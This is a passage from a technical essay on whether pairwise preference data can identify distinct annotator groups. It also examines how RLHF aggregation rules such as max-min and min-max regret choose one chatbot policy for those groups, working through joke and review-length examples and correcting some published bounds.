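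Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that such data identify the taste distribution of a mixed logit, whatever its shape. One choice per person is enough, and the data can be anonymous. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models. It assumes that each person follows a softmax whose scores are linear in known features, and it has four further conditions:

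- Each menu has at least three options.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the moments to determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify. The lognormal distribution, which econometricians sometimes use when everyone's taste has the same sign, does not.
- The features of each option can vary slightly in every direction around a common baseline. Fox and colleagues stress that this local variation is enough, while related proofs needed some features to vary over a very wide range.
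- People's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet with chatbot data. A response either contains a joke or doesn't, and a feature like that can't change by small amounts. If one feature is the square of another, the two can't vary independently. And when users write their own prompts, people who dislike jokes may ask different questions from people who enjoy them. Assigning prompts at random would fix only this last problem.

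Even when these conditions hold, the distribution may be hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that identification of the distribution's cumulative probabilities and quantiles is "necessarily irregular". No well-behaved estimator of them can therefore achieve the usual rate, at which the error halves each time the amount of data quadruples. The share of annotators who dislike jokes is one of these cumulative probabilities, so the theorem of Fox and colleagues doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of a minority's size.

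### Two answers from the same person

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient for learning diverse preferences "regardless of dataset size". This is true of their counterexample, in which each person makes one comparison, but they also consider a case in which each person makes many. If $p$ is the probability that a person chooses the first response in a pair, then

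$$\theta\cdot x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each pair gives one linear equation in that person's tastes, $\theta$. With $d$ features, $d$ suitably varied pairs determine $\theta$ exactly, even though every comparison is binary.

Chidambaram and colleagues regard this as impractical because a realistic reward model has many features. With 4,000 features, each person would have to judge at least 4,000 pairs, and in practice far more, because the equation uses the probability $p$ and a single answer gives only a noisy estimate of it.

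Learning how tastes are distributed over the population takes far fewer comparisons per user than learning one person's tastes. Two per user are enough under the other conditions of the three-option theorem. Chidambaram and colleagues write that no finite number of binary comparisons per user can recover this distribution, even with infinitely many users, but their proof covers only one comparison per user.

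To see why, suppose each person judges two pairs that differ in the same features, one by a factor $s$ and the other by a factor $t$. If the person's two answers are independent given their tastes, the data reveal

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(sB)-\tfrac12)(\sigma(tB)-\tfrac12)\big]\approx\frac{st\,\mathbb{E}[B^2]}{16}+\dots$$

The product of two odd functions is even, so this expression gives the even moments of $B$, which single votes don't provide. Its first term gives the average of $B^2$, and the terms in $st^3$, $st^5$ and so on give the averages of the higher even powers. Together with the odd moments from single votes, these determine the distribution.

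Suppose each annotator in the population divided over length compares a shorter and a longer answer on two topics, with a length difference of one unit each time. Someone with a taste of +2 or −2 follows that taste 88% of the time, so 79% of annotators choose the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times. If nobody cared about length, 50% would. Single votes split evenly in both populations, so telling them apart requires pairs of votes from the same annotator.

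It therefore matters whether answers are linked, meaning that they are known to come from the same person. A choice among three options also provides a link, because it shows that one person preferred the winner to both of the others.

### Measuring lasting disagreement

The results so far rely on softmaxes and known features. Saravanan and colleagues need neither because they ask only how much of the disagreement about a single pair would persist if the same people answered again.

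A vote for response 1 counts as +1 and a vote for response 0 as −1. Let $m$ be a person's average vote over many imagined repetitions, $\mu$ the mean of $m$ over the population, and $\tau$ its variance. Saravanan and colleagues call $\tau$ persistent disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same choice probability, and 1 if half the population always chooses one response and half always chooses the other. They prove that anonymous binary votes determine $\mu$ but not $\tau$, unless the vote is unanimous.

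Repeated judgments by the same annotators determine $\tau$ as well. The product of two answers, $YY'$, is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is $(1-\mathbb{E}[YY'])/2$. If the answers come from two annotators drawn at random, they are independent and $\mathbb{E}[YY']=\mu^2$. If they come from the same annotator, they are independent only given that person's $m$, so $\mathbb{E}[YY']=\mathbb{E}[m^2]=\mu^2+\tau$. Subtracting the two probabilities gives

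$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

A person's $m$ is twice their probability of choosing response 1, minus one. In the 70/30 example, that gives 0.462 for the majority type and −0.964 for the minority type. The variance is

$$\tau=0.7\times0.3\times(0.462+0.964)^2=0.427,$$

and half of that is 0.214, which matches the gap of 21 percentage points calculated earlier for this population.

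Persistent disagreement depends on how people vote and shows little about how strongly they feel. If the minority type scored the joke 100 points below the plain answer instead of four, $\tau$ would rise only from 0.427 to 0.449.

It doesn't reveal the size of the groups either. Suppose instead that the population had two equally large groups that chose the joke 84.4% and 19.0% of the time. Both $\mu$ and $\tau$ would be the same as in the 70/30 population, so no number of repeated pairs could distinguish the two populations. A third answer from each person could distinguish them, because all three answers would favour the joke for 27.4% of annotators in the 70/30 population and 30.4% in the other. Two groups give three unknowns, the size of one group and the two choice probabilities, and three linked answers provide just enough information to find them.

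Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data guarantees a correct decision about whether $\tau$ exceeds a chosen threshold. For one question, with 95% confidence and the true $\tau$ at least 0.1 from the threshold, the guarantee requires about 15,300 repeated pairs and 61,300 single votes. These figures cover the worst case, and in the 70/30 example, 500 repeated pairs would give an estimate of $\tau$ with a standard error of about 0.04.

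A developer who only wants the average $\tau$ over many questions can estimate it from three answers per question, two from one annotator and one from another. The first annotator's two answers show whether that person is consistent, and comparing one of them with the second annotator's answer shows whether the two people agree. With 1,000 questions like the joke example, the estimated difference between the within-person and between-person disagreement rates would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

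### Ties hidden by forced choice

Some annotators have no preference, can't compare the two responses or would rather not answer. If the interface makes them choose anyway, the data record a preference they don't have. Saravanan and colleagues define a third quantity, $\alpha$, as the share of answers that would be ties or abstentions if the interface allowed them. They assume that these annotators choose as if by flipping a fair coin.

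A 50/50 vote then has at least three possible explanations. Everyone may waver between two real preferences ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$), the population may consist of two firmly opposed halves ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$), or nobody may have a preference at all ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$). In general, the votes are compatible with any values that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

In the joke example $\mu$ is only 0.034, so the vote is compatible with as many as 97% of annotators having no preference.

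Repeated judgments reveal $\tau$ but not $\alpha$, because someone who flips a coin each time looks the same as someone who wavers. A "no preference" button reveals $\alpha$, but it leaves $\tau$ unknown because it doesn't show whether people who choose would choose the same way again. A developer needs both to decide how to handle a split vote. Wavering is a reason to average more votes, lasting disagreement may be a reason to personalise, and frequent abstention suggests that the question needs more context.

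Annotators with no preference may not choose as if flipping a fair coin. If 40% of annotators have no preference and always pick the answer on the left, while the rest split evenly, that answer gets 70% of the votes even though it isn't preferred overall. Repeating the question in the same layout would make matters worse, because the habit would look like a lasting preference. Randomising the layout would fix this, but not a tendency among people without a preference to pick the longer answer.

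### Mixtures with a free score for every response

Other researchers have studied mixtures of Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models in which each type has a separate score for every response, with no features connecting the scores. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, construct populations that can't be distinguished under such models, in which every type considers all the responses except one equally good.

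The joke example fits this pattern if we add more plain answers that everyone likes equally. The joke wins 51.7% of its comparisons with each plain answer, however many we add, and comparisons between two plain answers split evenly. All the paired comparisons therefore give only one informative number, which isn't enough to determine the size of the groups and both of their score gaps.

Menus of three add a second number, but identifying the mixture requires three. The table extends the earlier comparison to menus of four and adds a different mixture that was chosen to match the original population on pairs and triples.

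| Population | Joke's share against one plain answer | Against two | Against three | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type: +0.07 | 51.7% | 34.9% | 26.3% | +0.07 |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −4 | 51.7% | 40.6% | 33.5% | −0.50 |
| 50% at +1.49, 50% at −1.28 | 51.7% | 40.6% | 34.1% | +0.11 |

The two mixtures give identical shares on menus of two and three, but average utility is higher for the plain answer in one and for the joke in the other. Their shares differ on menus of four, but only by 0.6 percentage points. Even a rough test, which requires a difference of two standard errors, would need about 21,000 choices from menus of four.

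Zhao and Xia prove that choices from menus of up to $l$ options can't always identify $K$ types if $K\ge(l+1)/2$, so menus of up to three options aren't always enough to identify two types. They also prove that choices from menus of two, three and four options together do identify two types, as do rankings of four responses. These results are consistent with the theorem of Fox and colleagues, which relies on extra information from small variations in the features.

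The construction depends on exact ties, which are unusual. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, therefore ask whether a mixture is generically identifiable. A mixture is generically identifiable if the exceptions have zero probability when scores and group sizes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that paired comparisons generically identify two Bradley-Terry types if there are at least five responses and the data cover every pair. For choices from menus of three, four responses are enough.

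Counting unknowns helps explain these numbers. With $n$ responses, each of the two types has $n-1$ unknown score gaps, and the relative size of the groups is one more unknown. Four responses give seven unknowns but only six pairwise vote shares, while five give nine unknowns and ten vote shares. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues write the problem as a system of polynomial equations and use computer algebra to count the solutions for one choice of scores. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends the count to almost all other choices.

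Exact opposites and exact ties are among the exceptions. Populations close to an exception are identifiable in principle, but their data may be almost impossible to distinguish from a different population's. The theorem also needs far more overlap than preference datasets usually have. If each prompt has only two responses, every new prompt adds one vote share and two unknown score gaps, so the number of unknowns grows faster than the number of vote shares.

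Fang and colleagues note that many questions about Bradley-Terry mixtures with more than two types remain open. Mixtures are better understood when the data are full rankings. Full rankings of ten responses generically identify up to 24 types, although there are exceptions with six or more types. Rankings are informative partly because all the comparisons in a ranking come from the same person.

### Groups without exact opposites

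Anonymous paired comparisons can reveal hidden groups when the items' features are known. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026) prove in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* that such data identify a population with any finite number of types, provided that no type is indifferent to every feature and no two types have exactly opposite tastes. The feature differences must also vary in every direction around zero, and tastes must lie within a known range. No other distribution of tastes within that range, even a continuous one, fits the data.

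Opposite tastes cancel out in anonymous votes, so the votes reveal only how much more common each taste is than its opposite. If 70% of annotators have a taste of +1 for jokes and 30% have a taste of −4, these differences account for everyone, so there can be no hidden groups. If instead 60% have a taste of +1, 10% have −1 and 30% have −4, the votes show a surplus of 50 percentage points at +1 and 30 at −4. The remaining 20% of annotators cancel out, and they could equally well be indifferent or split into two strongly opposed groups of 10% each.

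Earlier mathematical work had shown that the mixture is unique among those with finitely many types, so the main advance is to rule out all other distributions too. The result suits latent-class logit better than mixed logit. A normal distribution of tastes usually includes many people with opposite tastes, so anonymous pairs aren't enough to confirm its shape.

The theorem is also compatible with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that anonymous votes can't reveal the average-reward ranking, because the two results treat features differently. Suppose jokes vary in strength and change each person's score in proportion to that strength. In the 70/30 population, the full-strength joke wins 51.7% of comparisons with the plain answer, a joke a fifth as strong wins 47.8%, and one three times as strong wins 66.7%. If everyone had the same taste, the share couldn't move from below half to above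 it as the jokes got stronger. The votes on mild jokes also show that the average taste is negative, because $\sigma$ is almost a straight line near zero.

Shirali and colleagues let every type score every response freely, so a mild joke needn't have a fifth of the effect. If the minority found every joke offensive, however mild, votes on mild jokes would give a misleading estimate of the average taste. Li and colleagues' stronger result is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that scores are linear in the features.

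Groups with nearly opposite tastes are also hard to detect. If half of annotators have a taste of +2 for a feature and half have −1.9, a response with one more unit of the feature wins 50.5% of comparisons. It would take about 34,000 such comparisons to distinguish that share from 50% by two standard errors, and more to show that there are two groups. Li and colleagues therefore require the groups' tastes to be a minimum distance from exact opposites when they bound the error in the estimated groups.

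Their method doesn't require the analyst to choose the number of types. It starts with many candidate taste vectors, then moves them and adjusts their weights to improve the fit. In simulations with 18,000 training answers, it predicted choice probabilities about as well as an EM algorithm given the correct number of types. But its theoretical error bound weakens quickly as features are added. For tastes within a fixed range, the bound on the squared error of the predicted probabilities is proportional to $(\ln n)^{d+1}/n$ for $n$ comparisons and $d$ features. With ten features and a million comparisons, that expression is in the millions, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a reward model with thousands of features.

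### What a data collector should record

The most useful addition to a preference dataset is an arbitrary code that links each annotator's judgments. A company that pays its annotators usually knows who made each judgment, so adding the code takes almost no work. Each person should judge at least three questions that involve the same tastes. More answers per person would make the groups easier to separate.

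Different annotators should also judge some of the same questions, and a small sample of questions should go back to the same people after a delay, with the layout randomised again. Comparing how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with their own earlier answers gives an estimate of $\tau$ that doesn't depend on a softmax or on any choice of features.

The record should include every response the annotator could choose from, the order in which the responses appeared and how the annotator got the prompt. At least some prompts should be assigned at random, because otherwise what looks like a difference in taste may be a difference in the questions people ask. Where possible, some pairs of responses should differ mainly in one feature, by an amount that varies from pair to pair.

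For some questions, annotators could rank three or four responses. This takes longer than a single comparison, but it provides several comparisons from the same annotator, which helps even if the data must stay anonymous. The interface should also offer "no preference" and "can't judge" as separate answers, since an annotator who finds two responses equally good gives different information from one who doesn't understand the question.

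## Choosing one policy from several reward models

Even if a mixture of logits captured the preferences of each group of annotators exactly, the developer would still have to decide how the chatbot should answer. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) first estimates a reward function for each party and then maximises a measure of welfare, which can be the average, product or minimum of the parties' expected rewards. Switching between measures changes one line of the algorithm, and the statistical error shrinks at the same rate for all three. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats maximising the minimum reward as the limiting case of a family of rules.

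A developer who can tell which group each user belongs to could avoid the choice by training a separate policy for each group. Otherwise everyone gets the same policy, and the developer needs a rule for deciding whose scores it follows.

### Max-min RLHF step by step

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a method that protects the worst-off group. The developer chooses the number of groups $K$, starts with $K$ reward models and then follows these steps:

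1. For each annotator, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that person's choices taken together. Assign the annotator to the model that makes them most probable.
2. Refit each reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, using only the comparisons made by the annotators assigned to it.
3. Repeat the first two steps until the assignments settle.
4. Calculate each group's expected reward under the current policy and find the group with the lowest.
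5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty. Then go back to step 4.

Steps 4 and 5 aim at the max-min objective,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first step multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's choices, so it needs data that links each choice to an annotator. With anonymous data, the method would have to assign each comparison separately. In the joke example, it could assign the 51.7% of votes for the joke to one model and the 48.3% against it to the other. Each model would then be trained on unanimous votes, and its score gap would grow without limit.

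Even with linked data, all-or-nothing assignment can exaggerate differences when each annotator makes only a few choices. Suppose everyone in the 70/30 population judges three similar pairs. The majority type chooses the joke 73% of the time and the minority type 2% of the time. Starting from the true scores, step 1 puts everyone who never chose a joke in the minority's group and everyone else in the majority's. It misplaces only 2% of the majority type and 5% of the minority type. But nobody in the minority's group has chosen a joke, so refitting pushes the group's score gap from −4 towards minus infinity. The next round leaves the assignments unchanged, so further rounds don't correct the error.

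The policy steps ignore the size of the groups, so a group with 1% of annotators counts as much as one with 99%. A small group's reward model is also trained on little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tries to fix the lack of data by learning a common set of features from everyone's comparisons, on the grounds that groups agree about many prompts. It fits only the weights on those features separately for each group.

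Step 4 averages over prompts before it compares groups, so a group that gets bad answers about politics may look well served because it gets good answers about cooking.

### Soft assignment and regret

Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm, EM-DPO, estimates the probability $h_{ik}$ that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$, rather than assigning each annotator to a single group. It uses the expectation-maximisation procedure for a latent-class logit. Calculating these probabilities requires annotator-linked data too.

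EM-DPO trains policies directly, without reward models. It starts with $K$ copies of the reference policy and scores a response for each group by how much more likely that group's policy makes it than the reference policy does. Annotator $i$'s comparisons help train every policy $k$, with weight $h_{ik}$. In the example with three pairs, an annotator who chose one joke has a 12% chance of belonging to the minority type under the true scores. The minority's training data therefore includes some votes for jokes, and with enough annotators the true gap of −4 stays the same from one round to the next.

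The developer can then offer each group its own policy or combine the policies into one. For the second case, Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret. If $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy for group $k$, the group's regret under a shared policy $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

The aim is to minimise the largest regret, again with a KL penalty. In principle, a developer could do this by repeatedly putting more weight on groups with high regret and improving the policy for the weighted groups. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding because it requires constant sampling from the policy and access to all $K$ policies at once.

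Their approximation, which takes less compute, alternates between running a few batches of direct preference optimisation, with annotators weighted by group, and updating the group weights. The training batches fit one softmax to the reweighted votes, whereas the exact method would combine people's scores. The drawback is that very strong preferences count for less than they would in an average of scores, as in any pooled fit.

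### What a single reward costs a group

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They assume that scores are linear in known features. Let $\phi^*$ be the taste vector fitted to everyone, $\phi_u$ the taste vector of group $u$, $\eta_u$ the group's share of the population and $D$ an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. Their Lemma 1 states that

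$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is, using the total variation distance. For a single pair, this distance is the difference between two groups' choice probabilities. $\epsilon$ is the distance between $u$ and some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group except $u$. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which is $0.73-0.02=0.71$ in the joke example.

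The lemma requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, so it doesn't cover every group. Suppose equal numbers of annotators have tastes of +2, 0 and −2 for length. Votes then split evenly on every pair, so the fitted taste is zero and a single reward represents the middle group perfectly.

The proof also assumes that one Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the vote shares of the whole mixture, which is true for a single pair but generally false for several. In the 70/30 population, for example, no single taste for jokes can match the votes on both mild and full-strength jokes. Training finds the closest softmax instead, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

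A weaker conclusion still holds. If there are two groups, scores are linear and feature differences vary in every direction, the fitted taste vector can't equal either group's unless the groups agree. If it equalled group $u$'s, the slope of that group's loss would be zero there. The slope of the other group's loss would then have to be zero there too. Each loss has only one minimum, so the two groups would have the same taste vector. This shows that a mismatch exists but not how large it is.

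Theorem 1 converts the mismatch into lost reward. It concerns the alignment gap, the difference between what group $u$ gets from its own best policy and what it gets from the single-reward policy, both measured by the group's expected reward minus the KL penalty. The published bound is

$$\text{gap}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2},$$

where $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and $L_\pi$ depends on the smallest probability that the policies give to any response.

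This bound doesn't follow from the proof. The proof derives a lower bound proportional to $\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|^2$ and then substitutes Lemma 1, but squares only the denominator. The numerator should be $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$. Because $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is less than one, the corrected bound is weaker.

The published bound is also false for groups that barely differ. One counterexample has a single pair with features 0 and 1, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. Half the annotators are indifferent and half have a taste of 0.01. The true gap for the second half is about 3 millionths of a point, but the theorem's lower bound is about 10 millionths.

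In fact there's no need for a bound, because the KL-regularised objective gives the gap exactly:

$$\text{gap}_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*).$$

In the joke example with $\beta=1$ and an even-handed reference, the single-reward policy includes the joke 52% of the time. The majority type loses 0.10 points under this policy and the minority type loses 1.39, so the single reward serves the minority much worse, as Chakraborty and colleagues argue.

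Their theorem doesn't show that learning a mixture and then training one policy would close the gap. They acknowledge that learning several reward functions doesn't settle what a single policy should do. No single policy can close the gap for two groups with different best policies, because the KL divergence in the exact formula is zero only when $\pi=\pi_u^*$. In the joke example, the policy that minimises the larger of the two gaps includes the joke 26% of the time and leaves both types 0.48 points short. Compared with the single-reward policy, the minority type gains a lot but the majority type loses.

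### Different policies from the same choices

The KL penalty affects all these figures, so we now remove it. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives response 1, the answer with the joke. The majority type scores response 1 higher than response 0 by one point, and the minority type scores it lower by four points. Every rule in the table uses the same choice probabilities.

| Rule | Where each type's zero lies | Probability of the joke |
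|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | Not needed | 1 |
| Average utility | Not needed | 0 |
| Max-min | Response 0 for both types | 0 |
| Max-min | Response 1 for both types | 1 |
| Max-min | Each type's less preferred response | 0.8 |
| Max-min | Each type's average over the two responses | 0.5 |
| Min-max regret | Not needed | 0.2 |

Under each of the first two rules, the sign of the score gap determines the choice. The gap is positive for the single softmax and negative for average utility.

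The max-min policy depends on which response is scored zero. If both types score response 0 at zero, the expected reward is $p$ for the majority type and $-4p$ for the minority type. The minority type's reward is never higher than the majority's, so the rule maximises $-4p$ and sets $p=0$. If both types score response 1 at zero, the expected rewards are $-(1-p)$ for the majority type and $4(1-p)$ for the minority type. The majority type's reward is now never the higher one, so the rule maximises $-(1-p)$ and sets $p=1$.

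More generally, if response 0 starts at zero for both types and we add $c$ points to all of the minority type's scores, the expected rewards become $p$ for the majority and $c-4p$ for the minority. The max-min policy sets $p=c/5$, where the two are equal, so as $c$ rises from 0 to 5 it goes from never including the joke to always including it.

Preference data cannot determine $c$, because choices depend only on differences between scores. The level of a fitted reward model therefore depends on arbitrary details such as how training was initialized. Step 4 of MaxMin-RLHF nevertheless compares these levels to decide which group is worst off.

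Regret avoids this problem because it compares a group's reward with the same group's best possible reward, so the constant cancels. The regrets here are $1-p$ and $4p$, which are equal at $p=0.2$. The comparison still assumes that a point means the same for both types. If the minority type judges with half as much noise, the regrets become $1-p$ and $2p$, and the policy includes the joke a third of the time.

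Like max-min, min-max regret does not depend on group size. The resulting policy would include the joke 20% of the time even if only one annotator in a thousand found it offensive.

### What each rule needs to compare

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, review what different rules assume about comparisons between people. They summarise theorems by Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts. The theorems require that society respect unanimous preferences and that its ranking of two outcomes depend only on how people fare under those two. Under these requirements, the permitted rule depends on what can be compared:

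| What is comparable between people | Rule that follows |
|---|---|
| Levels, but not differences | Favour the worst-off person (given a mild equity condition) |
| Differences, but not levels | Maximise a weighted sum |
| Both | Combine the average with a term for inequality |
| Neither | No rule satisfies both requirements |

Paired choices put a developer in the second row at best, because they can provide a common unit but not a common zero. The noise in people's choices provides the unit if it has the same spread for everyone, as Aouad and colleagues assume. A common unit justifies a weighted sum, but a worst-off rule needs further information. Shirali and colleagues likewise prove that only weighted sums depend solely on what choices reveal. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) also derives the choice of rule from what the designer can compare.

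Min-max regret isn't in the table because it breaks the requirement about pairs of outcomes. If the policy must always give the same response, response 0 has a maximum regret of 1 and response 1 has a maximum regret of 4, so response 0 is better. If we add a third response that the majority type scores six points above response 0 and the minority type scores ten points below response 0, the majority type's regret rises to 6 under response 0 and 5 under response 1. Response 1 now has the smaller maximum regret, although neither type has changed its scores for responses 0 and 1. The policy that min-max regret selects can therefore depend on responses that the policy never gives.

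### Objections and proposed remedies

In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) raise a version of this objection to the max-min objective. They point out that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the policy will largely follow that model and ignore the rest. They conclude that developers must normalise the rewards first.

How the scores are normalised matters as much as which rule is used. According to Wang and colleagues, some researchers subtract each group's lowest score, while others subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. In the joke example, max-min gives $p=0.8$ after the first normalisation and $p=0.5$ after the second, if the reference policy gives both options equal probability.

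Wang and colleagues instead subtract $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r_k/\beta}]$ from group $k$'s scores. This quantity is the highest value that the group's KL-regularised objective can reach, so subtracting it makes every group's best possible value zero. Their max-min policy therefore minimises the largest alignment gap. This is min-max regret with the KL penalty included in each group's loss. In the joke example with $\beta=1$, the resulting policy includes the joke 26% of the time.

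The solution also has a convenient form. If $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ are the groups' own best policies, the shared policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

with weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one. A developer who already has the separate policies can find the weights and combine the policies without more reinforcement learning. In the joke example the majority type gets a weight of 0.59 and the minority type 0.41. The normalisation removes differences in level but still relies on a common unit.

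Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, reject the common unit too. Doubling a person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for them, so their best policy reveals neither the level nor the unit of their rewards. They criticise earlier worst-off and product rules for depending on how the level or unit is chosen. Their objection to a common unit applies less directly to noisy comparisons, which can supply one if the noise is the same for everyone.

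Alamdari and colleagues use rankings of policies instead of scores. Under one of their rules, a group can veto a share of the possible policies equal to its share of the people. In the joke example, each value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is a policy. The majority type vetoes the lowest 70% of values and the minority type vetoes the highest 30%, which leaves $p=0.7$. The result depends on the size of each group but not on how much each group cares.

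Another option is to measure gains from a fixed starting point. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) compares bargaining rules, where the starting point is what each side gets if negotiations fail. Rescaling one side's payoffs changes the result under the worst-off rule but not under the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For a chatbot, the reference policy would be a natural starting point. But if the reference includes the joke half the time, any change helps one type and hurts the other, so the Nash rule leaves the policy as it is.

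A developer could also set the level by fixing the reward of one answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions assigning a reward of zero to "I don't know". The paper criticizes such anchors because they come from outside the preference data, and it calls the choice of anchor an open problem. Using this anchor for several groups would also assume that a non-answer is equally bad for all of them, which may be false if one group depends on the chatbot more than another.

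*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also compares each group's welfare with what that group would get from its best feasible policy. It seeks a policy under which the two are comparable for every group chosen in advance, even when groups overlap. But the guarantee is a ratio, so it depends on which level of welfare counts as zero.

Differences in scale can cause trouble even if the levels are comparable. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives an example with two groups. With budget $b$, the first gets a reward of $C(b+1)$ and the second gets $\varepsilon(b+1)$, where $C$ is huge and $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Max-min gives the whole budget to the second group, which hardly benefits. Min-max regret would give nearly all of it to the first, because that group has far more to lose. Whether this is fair depends on whether the rewards reflect real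 differences in need or just different uses of the scale.

Shilov and colleagues suggest choosing the rule first, then collecting the information it requires. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off group should collect information that makes levels comparable across groups. For a chatbot, this could mean asking annotators whether each response is acceptable, as well as which one they prefer. The answers would provide a common reference point if different groups mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable".

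### Does one group decide the max-min policy?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, propose a faster way to solve such problems. They focus mainly on training a model to be helpful while meeting safety constraints, but in an appendix they apply the method to MaxMin-RLHF and claim that one group's scores alone always determine the solution.

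Their method replaces the search for the worst-off group with a search over weights. For any fixed policy, the lowest expected reward among the groups equals the lowest weighted average of their rewards, since the weights can all go to the worst-off group. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights $\lambda$, so it's valid to swap the order of the two optimisations. For fixed weights, the best policy is the usual KL-regularised solution for the score $\sum_k\lambda_kr_k$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

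$$\min_{\lambda}\;D(\lambda),\qquad D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k\lambda_kr_k(x,y)\Big)\Big].$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Huang and colleagues prove that functions of this form are convex. The appendix nevertheless states that the best choice always puts all the weight on a single group, so a developer need only calculate $D$ for each group and pick the group with the lowest value.

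A convex function can have its minimum in the middle of the range, so the claim doesn't follow. A small example shows that it is false. One group scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other group has the opposite scores. With $\beta=1$ and an even-handed reference,

$$D(\lambda)=\ln\big(\tfrac12e^{\lambda}+\tfrac12e^{1-\lambda}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the first group's weight. This is 0.62 if either group gets all the weight and 0.50 if they share it equally. The max-min policy gives each response half the time, and each group gets an expected reward of 0.5 with no KL penalty. A policy based on the first group alone would leave the second with an expected reward of 0.27, or 0.16 after the penalty.

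The mistake may come from the order of the optimisations. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in the weights, so a single group attains the minimum. After the order is swapped, the policy changes with the weights, so the objective is no longer linear in them.

Increasing $\lambda_k$ changes $D$ at a rate equal to group $k$'s expected reward under the current policy. All the weight can therefore go to one group only if, under that group's best policy, no other group has a lower expected reward. In the joke example, the minority type meets this condition when both types give response 0 a score of zero. It no longer does if its scores are two points higher and the KL penalty is small, so whether one group is enough depends on the same arbitrary levels as the max-min policy does.

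Wang and colleagues combined a policy trained for positive film reviews with one trained for short reviews, and the weights settled at 0.386 and 0.614. Their normalised objective has the same mathematical form, so one of the weights should have approached zero if one group always decided the solution.

The error affects only the shortcut. Minimising $D$ over all the weights still gives the max-min solution, and the developer can then train the policy once, on the average of the groups' scores with those weights. Every KL-regularised max-min policy is therefore the best policy for some weighted average of the scores. The weights depend on the levels and gaps of the scores, not on the size of each group.

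## Experiments with simulated annotators

Nobody knows the true groups among real annotators, so it is hard to tell whether a method has sorted them correctly. Researchers can instead simulate groups of annotators with preferences they choose, then check whether a method finds those groups and how well the resulting policy serves each one.

### Positive reviews and short reviews

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue IMDb film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% always chose the continuation that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, and 20% always chose the shorter one. The policy trained with a single reward model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

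This was possible because neither group cared about the feature that mattered to the other, so their wishes didn't conflict. In the joke example, by contrast, every gain for one type is a loss for the other.

A single score can represent both preferences here. The annotators choose consistently, so a continuation's Borda count is its average percentile across their rankings, which is 0.8 times its positivity percentile plus 0.2 times its brevity percentile. If the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted score is therefore highest for a continuation that is both the most positive and the shortest. The long reviews probably came from the policy step, where a gain in positivity counted four times as much as an equal gain in brevity. MaxMin-RLHF instead optimizes for brevity whenever the minority is worse off.

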